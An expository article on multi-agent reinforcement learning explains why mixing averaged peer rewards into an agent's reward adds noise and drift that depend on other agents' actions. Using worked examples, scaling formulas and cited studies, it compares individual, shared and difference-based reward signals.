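# Averaged peer rewards in multi-agent learning: why other agents' actions make them unstable, and what can replace them

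## Background: how several agents learn from rewards at once

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list traffic signals, power dispatch, finance and robot control among the field's applications.

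Designers who want learning agents to cooperate often make each agent's reward depend partly on how well its peers, the other learning agents in the same environment, do. The simplest way is to mix the average of the peers' rewards into the agent's own. That average depends on the peers' actions as well as the agent's, and much research is about coping with this dependence or finding a steadier signal.

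### One robot on a grid

Warehouse robots make a convenient example. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, model the floor as a grid of cells, some of which hold obstacles. Each robot has its own starting cell and its own goal cell, and at every time step it picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stop. The state is the situation in which the robot chooses, meaning where it stands, where its goal lies and what is around it. After the action comes a reward, from a fixed schedule:

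| What the robot does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moves towards its goal | −0.070 |
| Moves away from its goal | −0.075 |
| Stays put on its goal | 0 |
| Stays put anywhere else | −0.075 |
| Collides with an obstacle or another robot | −0.5 |
| Finishes | 3 |

Almost everything a robot does carries a penalty, so a short route earns more reward than a long one. The penalty for a single collision is about the same as for seven moves. A step in the right direction earns only 0.005 more than a step in the wrong one, so a robot that considered only its next reward would have very little to guide it. Most of the incentive to take a good route comes from the reward of 3 at the end.

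The robot chooses actions using its policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. Learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 ten steps ahead is worth about 1.05 now.

Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan published in 1992, is one of the most common ways to learn such a policy. The agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. That number, the Q-value Q(s, a), is its estimate of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step the agent corrects one entry. The rule, as Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives it, is:

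Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received and s′ is its new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value the table currently holds for any action a′ the robot could take in s′. Adding r to the discounted maximum gives a new estimate of the action's value, and the square bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new observation moves the Q-value. At 0 the Q-value does not change, and at 1 the new estimate replaces it.

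Suppose the table holds 1.00 for "right" in some cell. The robot moves right, towards its goal, and receives −0.070. The best entry for the new cell is 1.30. With γ = 0.9 the new estimate is −0.070 + 0.9 × 1.30 = 1.10, which is 0.10 above the old value. With α = 0.1 the entry moves a tenth of the way, to 1.01. Repeated updates like this spread the effect of the reward of 3 at the goal back, cell by cell, to the cells from which a robot can reach the goal.

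The same rule has a second form, which comes from multiplying out the bracket:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Written this way, a Q-value is a running average. Each update gives the new estimate weight α and reduces the weight of all earlier ones. Anything that changes r or s′ therefore affects the average, whether or not the agent caused the change.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never learn about the other actions, so it also has to explore. It usually does this by choosing a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Q-learning provably converges to the true Q-values for a single agent that observes the full state, explores enough and lowers its learning rate over time.

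The logic changes little in practice, with two adjustments. Real problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it, and training reduces the square of the same gap. A robot on a warehouse floor normally sees only its surroundings, so the history of what it has seen and done is used in place of the state.

### Several robots at once

With a second learning robot on the floor, the same action by robot A can lead to different rewards and different states, depending on what robot B does. If A steps towards its goal into an empty cell while B stays where it is, A receives −0.070 and moves into that cell. If B tries to step into the same cell in the same time step, the two collide, each receives −0.5, and under the rules of the grid neither moves.

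The outcome of each time step depends on the joint action, which is the combination of actions all agents take in that step. The standard formal model for this is the Markov game, which *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) uses. Like the single-agent problem, it has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. The transition function T(s, **a**, s′) gives the probability that the joint action **a** leads from state s to state s′, and each agent i has a reward function Rᵢ(s, **a**). Unlike in the single-agent problem, both functions take the joint action as input, and each agent controls only its own part of it.

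One obvious response is to learn values for joint actions. A single learner could hold a Q-value for every combination of the robots' actions, and could then distinguish "A right, B stop", which is fine, from "A right, B left", which is a collision. But each extra agent multiplies the number of combinations by the number of its actions. Matignon and colleagues give the case of 7 agents with 6 actions each, where a learner of joint actions needs 6⁷ = 279,936 values for every state. For 20 robots with the grid's five moves, it would need about 95 trillion.

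### Learning without seeing the peers

The alternative is for each agent to run ordinary Q-learning on its own actions and leave the peers out of the table. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, named this kind of agent an independent learner and set it against the joint-action learner, which can see what the others did. For agent i the update becomes:

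Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ) ]

This is the single-robot rule with an index i added to identify the agent. The other agents' actions still affect rᵢ and s′, but agent i's table has no column for them. A team of 7 agents with 6 actions each now stores 7 × 6 = 42 values per state, and this number grows linearly with the number of agents.

Claus and Boutilier's smallest example shows the difference between joint-action and independent learners. Two agents repeatedly choose between two actions, and there is no state to track. If their actions match, both receive 10; otherwise, both receive 0. With no later state to value, the update has no look-ahead term, and each Q-value moves towards the rewards its action brings. A joint-action learner ends up with four values, one for each pair of actions, two near 10 and two near 0. An independent learner has only two, one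 for each of its own actions. While its partner chooses at random, both values settle around 5, because each action earns 10 half of the time and 0 the other half.

In this game, the independent learners coordinated quickly once the agents began to favour the actions with higher Q-values, even though they ignored their partners' actions. Across 100 trials, the joint-action learners did only somewhat better. Claus and Boutilier's explanation is that a joint-action learner still has to guess what its partner will do. When it weights its four values by that guess, it gets nearly the same two numbers that the independent learner already had. The game is small and forgiving, so the result shows only that seeing the peers' actions is not automatically a large advantage.

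The stronger reason for using independent learners is that the alternative is often unavailable. Matignon and colleagues, who work on robots, point out that a robot must infer its neighbours' actions from its own sensors, which is hard to do reliably. Jiang and colleagues add cases in which no global information exists or the number of agents keeps changing. In the strict version of the setting they survey, agents do not share actions, experiences, network parameters or anything else.

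Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between the two extremes. The learning algorithm can use all information during training, typically in a simulator, but each agent then acts only on what it can observe itself. QMIX, a well-known method of this kind, learns a single team value composed of per-agent values, so that each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) compared QMIX with an independent learner and a third method whose value estimates use central information, and QMIX performed best on simulated warehouse tasks with rare rewards. The three methods differ in more than their access to information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning independently, but it fits the general expectation that central information helps when it is available.

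### Three ways to hand out rewards

Nothing so far fixes whose success an agent's reward should reflect, and designers have three main arrangements to choose from.

Each agent can receive its own reward, as in the reward schedule on Song and colleagues' grid and in Robotic Warehouse, a widely used simulator in which robots fetch requested shelves and carry them to a delivery point. The signal is clear because the robot that delivers a shelf receives the reward for it. But Song and colleagues report that robots that learn this way are egocentric and aggressive, that they block one another's paths or collide, and that the team as a whole does worse.

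All agents can instead share one reward. Amato's introduction covers this setting, which is the most popular one in recent work. *Coordination Matters* (2026) converts Robotic Warehouse to it by giving every robot the sum of the individual rewards, so no robot can gain at the team's expense. Matignon and colleagues call a game with a shared reward fully cooperative.

When agents share a reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. Suppose four robots each receive a shared reward of 1 in one time step. One has just delivered a shelf, another is waiting at the end of an aisle after letting the first one through, and the other two are driving around with nothing to carry. All four raise their estimate of the value of whatever they were doing. Working out how much of an outcome is due to one agent's action is called credit assignment, and the shared reward alone does not give enough information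 to do it. *Coordination Matters* uses the separate rewards to count each robot's deliveries for its statistics, but the robots learn only from the sum. Even the separate rewards would give no credit to the robot that gave way, which helped without delivering anything.

The remaining arrangement is a compromise: each agent mixes its own reward with a signal about its peers. Song and colleagues write it as

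mixed rewardᵢ = (1 − w) × rᵢ + w × Iᵢ

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and Iᵢ is some measure of how cooperative its action was. The mixing weight w is the share of the peer signal in the total. At w = 0 the agent is entirely selfish, and at w = 1 it is entirely altruistic and ignores its own reward. (Song and colleagues, like several other groups, use α for this weight, which invites confusion with the learning rate.) The intuitive choice for Iᵢ is the averaged peer reward, the mean of the rewards that all the other agents received in the same step. The reasoning is that if the others did well, the agent's action cannot have harmed them much. Whether that inference is sound is a separate matter, since the others' rewards also reflect their own choices.

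A small example on the grid shows what the mixture is meant to do. Robots A and B stand next to the same free cell, which is one step along A's route and is B's goal. If A drives in and B waits, A receives −0.070 and B receives −0.075. If A waits and B drives in, A receives −0.075 and B receives 3. Based on its own reward, A does slightly better by going first. With w = 0.5 and B as the only peer, A's mixed reward is about −0.07 for going first and about 1.46 for waiting, so A does better by waiting.

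The mixed reward includes the other two arrangements as special cases, apart from a difference in scale. When w is 0, each agent receives only its own reward. When w is (n − 1)/n in a team of n agents, which is 0.75 for four robots, the agent's own reward and each peer's reward all have weight 1/n, so every agent receives the team average. This is the summed reward of *Coordination Matters* divided by n. Raising w from 0 to (n − 1)/n therefore moves from individual rewards to a fully shared one, and raising it further gives each peer's reward more weight than the agent's own.

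The weight w makes no difference when all agents receive the same payoff r, because the average of the peers' payoffs is then also r, and (1 − w) r + w r = r. Learning from averaged peer rewards is then the same as learning from a shared reward, so results about shared rewards carry over unchanged. This is useful because much of the analysis of independent learners, including that of Claus and Boutilier and of Matignon and colleagues, assumes identical payoffs. Those results no longer apply directly when payoffs differ and w does not equalize the agents' rewards.

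## What the average of the peers' rewards measures

Once agents have different payoffs, the peer signal changes what they learn, so its exact definition matters. For agent i in a team of n, the averaged peer reward is

Iᵢ(s, **a**) = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ rⱼ(s, **a**)

where the sum runs over every agent j except i. Each rⱼ depends on the whole joint action **a**, so Iᵢ does too.

Versions of this formula appear under several names. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) average only over agents within a fixed distance. Song and colleagues describe their own formula as the case where that distance goes to infinity. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) reach the same mixture from game theory, using players who sign a contract to keep a share of their rewards and split the rest equally among the others. When the players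 keep three quarters, each receives the mixed reward for w = 0.25.

Song and colleagues extend the idea that a high average means no harm was done, adding that a low average indicates poor cooperation. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same reasoning to traffic lights, treating low rewards at the neighbouring intersections as a sign that a light's last choice was bad for them. This sometimes works, as in the earlier example of two robots beside the same free cell, where the peer's reward correctly favoured waiting. But an agent's choice is only one possible cause of its peers' low rewards.

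### One action, two scores

Song and colleagues give a case in which the inference fails. Two robots are close together, each heading to its own goal, and one pair of moves is optimal for them. Robot 1 makes its move from that pair. If robot 2 makes the matching move, robot 2 receives −0.070, which is also robot 1's averaged peer reward because robot 2 is its only peer. If robot 2 makes a different move, the two collide, robot 2 receives −0.5, and robot 1's averaged peer reward is also −0.5.

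Robot 1 takes the same optimal action in the same state both times, but its score differs by 0.43, which is 86 times the difference in reward between a step towards the goal and a step away from it.

The collision example doesn't isolate the effect of peer rewards. Robot 1 also receives −0.5 for the collision, so its own reward swings just as much, and a learner with no peer signal would have the same trouble. In a clearer case, robot 2 drives into a shelf on the far side of the warehouse and receives −0.5 under the same reward schedule. Robot 1 has just taken a correct step and receives −0.070 for itself and a peer score of −0.5, so the instability comes entirely from the peer signal.

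A bad action can also get a good score. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents that collect resources on a grid and share a reward of 1 for each resource collected. Agent A sees a resource and moves away from it, while agent B collects another in the same step. The reward is positive, so A may learn to repeat a move that hurt the team. Giving each agent its own reward plus the averaged peer reward would not help, because A's peer score is B's reward, which is also 1.

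*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) describes an early experiment in which several learning agents, including a Q-learner, received the average of everyone's rewards. They did worse than when they competed, according to the paper because the other agents' movements made it harder to judge an action. After the experimenters removed an agent that acted at random, the learners did slightly better than when competing, though learning took many iterations. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, since the learners had already failed in the competitive version because of the size of the state space.

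### Own effect, noise and drift

For each of its own actions, an independent learner can only learn an average over the things its peers might have done. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of an agent's action as a sum over the other agents' possible actions, each weighted by its probability. The same step gives the expected value of the peer signal:

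mᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s) × Iᵢ(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ)

Here **a**₋ᵢ is the actions of all the peers, and the sum runs over every possible combination of those actions. The weight π₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s) is the probability of each combination, which is the product of the peers' individual probabilities because the agents choose at the same time without seeing one another's choices.

Three quantities follow from this formula:

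- The **own effect** is the difference in mᵢ between two of agent i's actions while the peers' policies stay the same. It is the part the designer was after.
- The **noise** is Iᵢ − mᵢ, the distance between one observed score and its expected value. It averages to zero as long as the policies stay fixed.
- The **drift** is the change in mᵢ, for the same state and the same action, when the peers' policies change.

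Foerster and colleagues identify the weight π₋ᵢ as the part of their equation that changes during training. The reward function and the rules for moving between states stay fixed, so all of the drift comes from the peers' learning.

In the collision example, suppose robot 2 makes the colliding move with probability q and the matching move otherwise. Robot 1's optimal action then has an expected score of −0.070 − 0.43q. If robot 2 improves from q = 0.5 to q = 0.1, this expected score drifts up by 0.172, from −0.285 to −0.113, even though robot 1's action is the same. The score is still noisy at q = 0.1, where the observed value is 0.043 above the expected value nine times in ten and 0.387 below it one time in ten.

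### The junction

A slightly larger example distinguishes the three quantities. Agent i and peer j reach a narrow junction at the same time. Agent i either yields or pushes through. Peer j goes with probability p and otherwise waits. When j goes, it receives 1 if i yielded and −1 if i pushed through. When j waits, it receives 0. A distant peer, k, receives +5 or −5 with equal probability, whatever i and j do.

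With two peers, the averaged peer reward is half the sum of their rewards:

| Joint action of i and j | Reward of j | Iᵢ when k gets +5 | Iᵢ when k gets −5 | Mean of Iᵢ over k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i yields, j goes | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| i yields, j waits | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| i pushes, j goes | −1 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| i pushes, j waits | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

Since j goes with probability p, the expected score is 0.5p for yielding and −0.5p for pushing. The gap is p, so yielding looks better by 0.9 when p = 0.9. If j becomes hesitant and p falls to 0.1, yielding looks better by only 0.1, although the payoff table has not changed.

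A single observation can contain all three parts. Suppose i learned about yielding when p was 0.9, so it expects 0.45. Now p is 0.1, i yields, j waits, and k receives +5. Agent i sees only the score of 2.5, which is the sum of the expected 0.45, a drift of −0.40, and noise of 2.45, nearly all of it from k.

Noise alone can reverse a comparison. If i yields once and pushes once, pushing gets the higher score whenever k loses in the first trial and wins in the second, which happens one time in four. More trials reduce that risk, and the number needed depends on both the number of peers and the size of their rewards.

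When j hardly ever goes, yielding helps j less often, so 0.1 is the correct expected gain for j's present policy, and in that sense drift is not an error. But j may be hesitant because i has been pushing, and the formula cannot show whether yielding would be more useful if j behaved differently.

At this junction, the peers' average reward is higher when i yields than when i pushes for every p above 0, and the two actions tie at p = 0. The size of the gap matters once i's own reward is added to the mixture. Suppose pushing also saves i a small delay, worth 0.3. Yielding then has the higher mixed reward only if w × p is greater than (1 − w) × 0.3. At p = 0.9 this holds for any w above 0.25, but at p = 0.1 it requires a w above 0.75. If a designer chose w = 0.5 while j was bold, i would switch to pushing after j became hesitant.

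### When the peers' policies do not affect the ranking

The gap at the junction depends on p because i's effect on j depends on what j does. If j waits, i's choice makes no difference to j. Some games don't have this dependence.

Suppose that the averaged peer reward splits into two terms, one that depends only on i's action and one that depends only on the peers' actions:

Iᵢ(s, **a**) = F(s, aᵢ) + G(s, **a**₋ᵢ)

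When i compares two actions, a and b, the expected value of G is the same for both and cancels:

mᵢ(s, a) − mᵢ(s, b) = F(s, a) − F(s, b)

In this separable case, no policy appears on the right-hand side, so the expected difference between i's actions stays the same whether the peers play at random, play well or change their policies. The signal is still noisy, and both scores can still drift, but they drift together.

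Willis and colleagues build a Prisoner's Dilemma from rules that have this property. A player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives 3 to the other. When agent i cooperates, the peer's reward is therefore 3 higher, whatever the peer does. If the peer cooperates with probability q, its expected reward is 4 − q when i cooperates and 1 − q when i defects. Both values rise by 1 as the peer goes from always cooperating to always defecting, but the gap stays at 3. Cooperating lowers i's own reward by 1, so any mixing weight w above 0.25 makes it the better action against every peer policy. The version of the junction with a delay has no such fixed threshold.

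A closely related property is additivity, also known as equal gains from switching. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, call a game additive if a player's gain from switching action does not depend on what the others do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this means T − R = P − S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. The game that Willis and colleagues built meets this condition, since 4 − 3 = 1 − 0. The familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not, since 5 − 3 = 2 and 1 − 0 = 1. With those payoffs, i's cooperation is worth 3 to a cooperating peer and 4 to a defecting one, so the gap in the peer signal varies between 3 and 4 with the peer's policy. This is a mild departure from additivity because the gap never changes sign.

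In the version of the Stag Hunt that Foster and colleagues use, cooperation brings a benefit only if both players cooperate, and a player who cooperates loses some reward either way. Agent i's cooperation therefore gives a cooperating peer the full benefit and a defecting peer nothing. The junction has the same structure, since yielding matters only if j goes.

Foster and colleagues' condition on the peer's payoff is equivalent to separability of the peer signal when there are two agents, but it is too weak when there are more. For example, j might receive a bonus only when i and k both help. The gain j gets from switching its own action can be the same whatever i and k do, so the game can be additive for j, but the value of i's help still depends on whether k helps. A sufficient condition is that every reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. *Nash equilibria for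 total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) uses this as half of the definition of a class called ARAT (additive reward and additive transition). Linear public goods games meet the condition because every contribution adds a fixed amount to a pool that all players share equally, so agent i's contribution raises each peer's payoff by the same amount whether or not the others contribute. The warehouse grid does not meet it, because a collision depends on the actions of two robots together.

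Separable rewards guarantee the ranking only within one time step. A Q-value also includes future rewards, and the next state depends on the peers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the probability of the next state, from one agent's perspective, as another sum over the other agents' actions weighted by their policies. Maisonhaute and colleagues conclude that even an agent whose reward depends on nobody else still faces a changing problem. With the additive transitions in ARAT, the peers do not influence how much i's present action changes the next state, but the value of that state still depends on how the peers will act there.

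Sharing rewards can also disrupt learning in practice, even when agents do not affect each other. *All learning is local* (Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, 2003) placed ten agents in a five-by-five grid world where their actions did not interfere, and gave each agent the sum of all ten rewards, which is separable. In a typical run, about half of the ordinary Q-learners found the optimal policy while the rest were still exploring. When the others found it too and the total reward rose, the early learners' performance dropped sharply. The paper says the change made them "unlearn" their good behaviour.

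How can this happen if the gap is constant? A Q-learner does not measure both actions at the same moment. Take an action worth 1 and another worth 0, with the Q-values already correct and a learning rate of 0.5. The peers then improve and add 5 to every reward. If the agent happens to explore the worse action next, that Q-value jumps from 0 to 2.5 and overtakes the better action, whose value of 1 dates from before the rise. The agent now prefers the worse action until it has tried the better one often enough to bring its value up to date. (The example ignores later states, but the same thing can happen with them.)

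Chang and colleagues' solution supports this reading. They modelled the total reward as the agent's own reward plus a term for everyone else that changes in small random steps. Each agent estimated that term, subtracted it, and learned only from what was left. Seven of the ten agents then reached the optimal policy. The other three settled on slightly worse policies, which Chang and colleagues attributed mostly to the exploration rate.

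### Random rewards and delayed rewards

Two familiar difficulties of single-agent learning resemble this one, and it helps to keep them separate.

One source of noise is randomness in the reward itself. Peer k at the junction is a pure case, like a slot machine that returns +5 or −5 at even odds. The odds never change, so averaging over enough trials removes the effect, and the convergence guarantee for a single Q-learner covers it. By contrast, the joint action fully determines peer j's reward, which is 1, −1 or 0. That reward looks random to i only because i cannot see j's move. If i could see it, this part of the noise would disappear, but k's reward would still be unpredictable.

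The probability p that j will go also changes, partly in response to i. If i yields a fraction y of the time, going is worth 2y − 1 to j on average, so going beats waiting only if i yields more than half the time. If i mostly pushes, j will learn to wait, which lowers p and the measured merit of yielding. A slot machine's odds, by contrast, don't depend on the player's habits. Maisonhaute and colleagues similarly distinguish a single-agent problem that changes because the environment does from a multi-agent problem that changes because other agents learn, even if the environment is fixed.

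The other difficulty is delay. In chess, to use Maisonhaute and colleagues' example, the reward comes only at the end of the game, and the player has to work out which of its own moves earned it. At the junction, all the rewards arrive in the same step, but i still cannot tell what its action contributed, because it does not know which agents' actions caused them. Conversely, a program that learns chess against an opponent with a fixed policy has a long delay but no drift.

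The two problems occur together in a warehouse. Suppose robot i gives way, and its only peer reaches its goal six steps later and receives 3. Robot i's averaged peer reward at that later step is 3, whatever i is doing. Q-learning passes this reward back through the look-ahead term, and with γ = 0.9 about 1.59 of it reaches the decision to give way. But the peer's penalties during those six steps are passed back the same way, including one for a collision with a shelf that had nothing to do with i.

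## How the peers' actions add noise, and how it grows with their number

If the peers' policies stay fixed, the averaged peer reward contains the agent's own effect and noise but no drift. The agent can then learn how its action affects its peers by repeating the action and averaging the reward over those trials. The number of trials it needs depends on the size of its effect relative to the noise, and both change with the number of peers.

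### Counting the trials

Let agent i have m peers. Its choice between two actions changes the rewards of h of them by an amount d each and leaves the rest alone. The average divides the total change by m, so the own effect is

hd / m

Each peer's reward also varies from trial to trial. Let s be its standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from its mean. If the peers' rewards vary independently, high and low ones partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is

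s / √m

Adding peers therefore reduces the noise, but it reduces the own effect faster. The ratio of effect to noise is

(hd / m) ÷ (s / √m) = hd / (s√m)

To compare two actions, the agent tries each one n times and subtracts one mean score from the other. If a single score has standard deviation σ, this difference has a standard error (its own typical error) of σ√(2/n). A common rule of thumb asks for an effect of at least two standard errors, which would leave the agent with the wrong order about one time in 44. Solving for n gives

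n = 8σ² / (own effect)² = 8s²m / (hd)²

The number of trials grows in proportion to m. The example has one affected peer (h = 1), s = 0.2 and d = 0.43, which is the difference between a normal step and a collision on Song and colleagues' grid. The last column of the table covers the case where all the peers' rewards rise and fall together.

| Peers m | Own effect | Noise | Effect ÷ noise | Trials per action, independent noise | Trials per action, fully correlated noise |
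|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 1.08 | 7 | 28 |
| 16 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.54 | 28 | 443 |
| 64 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 111 | 7,089 |

If the noise is independent across peers, going from 4 peers to 64 cuts the ratio of the agent's effect to the noise to a quarter of its value, so the agent needs 16 times as many trials to detect its effect equally well. Summing the peers' rewards instead of averaging them doesn't help, because it multiplies the effect and the noise by the same number.

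The result depends on h staying small. A robot that parks in the only aisle to the delivery point delays everyone, so h = m, and the ratio becomes d√m / s, which rises with the size of the team. The scaling problem arises for agents that affect only a few others, as most do in a large warehouse.

A larger team also weakens the incentive to avoid harming a peer, and more trials can't fix this. An action that lowers one peer's reward by 0.43 lowers the average by less than 0.005 once there are more than 86 peers. A robot gains 0.005 by stepping towards its goal instead of away from it, so with a mixing weight of 0.5, even a robot with perfect estimates would then harm its peer to step towards its goal.

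At the junction from the previous section, with p = 0.5, the average score for yielding is 0.5 higher than for pushing, and a single score has a standard deviation of about 2.5. The formula gives about 200 trials per action, but only two if the distant peer k is removed.

A Q-learner with a constant learning rate α gives older trials less weight, so in the long run its estimate is only about as precise as a plain average of (2 − α)/α trials. At α = 0.1 that is 19 trials, but the junction requires 200, so α has to be about 0.01. With a learning rate that low, the agent's estimate adjusts slowly when its peers change their policies.

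### When the peers' rewards vary together

Peers' rewards rarely vary independently. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes individual noise, which is separate for each agent, from local noise, which is shared by agents that take the same action in the same state, and global noise, which is the same for everyone. In a warehouse, a wheel slipping on one robot would be individual noise, and a floor-wide drop in radio signal that slows every robot would be global noise. The peers' choices can also make their rewards correlated. If one robot stops in a busy aisle and delays the ten behind it, all ten rewards fall in the same step.

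If the peers' rewards vary in perfect step, nothing cancels, and the noise in the average stays at s however many peers there are. The own effect still shrinks as 1/m, so the trials needed grow with the square of m. For intermediate cases, let ρ be the correlation between any two peers' rewards. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

s² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

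Even a weak correlation between peers matters in a large team. With 64 peers and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 7.3 times what it would be with independent peers, and the number of trials needed per action rises from 111 to about 809.

### A limit on learning from the total

These counts assume a simple learner that averages its scores. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no algorithm can do much better if it receives only the team's total reward.

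The proof uses a problem with n agents, one state and one step. Each agent has a right action, which earns a reward of 1, and a wrong action, which earns 0. The agents don't affect each other, and the rewards contain no randomness. The algorithm chooses every agent's action, but after each trial it receives only the fraction of actions that were right.

That fraction can take only n + 1 values, so t trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵗ different records. An algorithm without randomness bases its final policy on this record, so it has at most (n + 1)ᵗ policies to end up with. If a coin flip decides which action is right for each agent, the chance that any given policy is right for 90% of them or more is at most e^(−0.32n). Unless the number of possible records is large enough to make up for this tiny probability, the algorithm will probably end with a poor policy. To guarantee a result within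 0.05 of the best possible score of 1, it needs at least

t ≥ [0.32n + log(1/4)] / log(n + 1)

trials. Bagnell and Ng extend the result to algorithms that use randomness. Apart from the logarithm, the requirement grows linearly with the number of agents, as in the simple derivation for independent noise.

Bagnell and Ng illustrate the bound with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, and suggest that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. With the formula's constants included, the bound is about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. This is the worst case, so some problem of this kind needs that many trials, but others may need fewer.

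The bound also applies only to algorithms that use nothing but the total. If each agent could see its own reward, it would solve this problem in two trials by trying each action once. For more general problems, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials needed grows only with log n if the algorithm has access to every agent's separate reward, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 doubles that factor. The proof assumes that each agent's state directly influences only a limited number of neighbours, that the algorithm knows who they are, and that an exploration policy visits every local situation often enough. The algorithm estimates a model of the whole system from the local data and solves it offline, which can take a lot of computation.

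They also ran a simpler test on a ring of computers that fail at random. Each failure makes the neighbouring computers more likely to fail, and the agents decide which machines to reboot. Agents that learned only from their own machine's reward learned much faster than agents that learned from the total reward, but they were not guaranteed to find the best policy for the network, because their own rewards left out the benefit of a reboot to the neighbours.

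### The same growth in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, without a table of Q-values, making an action more probable in proportion to the reward that follows it. When agents share a reward, that reward also depends on the other agents' actions, which adds noise to each agent's update.

*TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) splits the measure of success behind agent i's update into a part from its own rewards and a part from everyone else's, and concludes that the variance of the update grows approximately linearly with the number of agents. But the derivation only gives an upper limit on the total variance in terms of the variances of the two parts, and doesn't work out how the variance of the others' part grows. That variance grows linearly if the other agents contribute independently, but with the square of their number if their contributions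 rise and fall together, as in the correlated case above.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance as the noise from the agent's own exploration plus (N − 1) times the noise from one other agent. They checked this in a one-step game in which N agents each assign a unit of demand to one of N resources and share the cost of congestion. They could compute the exact gradient in this game and measure how far the estimates scattered around it. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. It grew 640-fold while the number of agents grew 300-fold, which is slightly faster than linear growth.

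Noise on this scale matters only if it slows learning. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) tests this on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Every agent writes an answer, a router picks one, and only that answer earns a reward. Under the shared-reward rule, every agent learns from that reward, whoever wrote the answer. The alternative subtracts from the reward an estimate of what the team would have earned without the agent, and is closely related to the difference reward covered in a later section. Before training, updates from the shared reward were about 2.4 times as noisy as those from the alternative in teams of three, 6.7 times in teams of six and 11 times in teams of nine.

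In teams of nine, the agent with the cleaner signal beat the one with the shared reward in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. At the highest of the three main learning rates, 4 of the 10 agents with the shared reward ended clearly worse than they had started, while none with the cleaner signal did. In teams of three, where Ben-Gal and Tong tested a different low-noise signal, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy and training showed no difference. A cleaner signal may therefore help only once the team is large enough for noise to be the main obstacle. The agents in these teams did not interact, and the comparison could turn out differently when they do.

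### Learnability

Comparing reward signals in general requires a measure of how clearly each one reflects the agent's own action. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call it learnability and define it as a ratio:

learnability = (how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own state) ÷ (how strongly it responds to the states of all the others)

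Their formula measures both quantities as gradient sizes and includes an agent's actions in its state. When actions are discrete, as at the junction, we can approximate the ratio by swapping them. With p = 0.5, switching agent i between yielding and pushing while the peers' outcomes stay the same changes the averaged peer reward by 0.5 on average. Redrawing the peers' outcomes while i's action stays the same changes it by 2.6 on average. The learnability is therefore about 0.19, but it would be 2 without k in the average.

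Wolpert and colleagues tested how much this matters in a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night's reward is highest when six agents come and falls if the bar is emptier or fuller. The agents are independent learners, and Wolpert and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding them:

- **Shared total:** every agent receives the sum of all seven nights' rewards.
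- **Equal split:** the agents who attend a night divide that night's reward equally among themselves.
- **Total minus the agent's absence:** each agent receives the shared total minus what the total would have been without it.

Subtracting from the shared total what it would be without the agent removes much of the variation that the other 167 agents cause. Wolpert and colleagues put the learnability of the resulting signal at about 11 times that of the shared total. Both signals eventually led the agents to the best outcome, but the shared total took longer. When only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the other signal. When all nights counted equally, it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. Learnability therefore correctly identified the slower signal but did not predict how much slower it would be.

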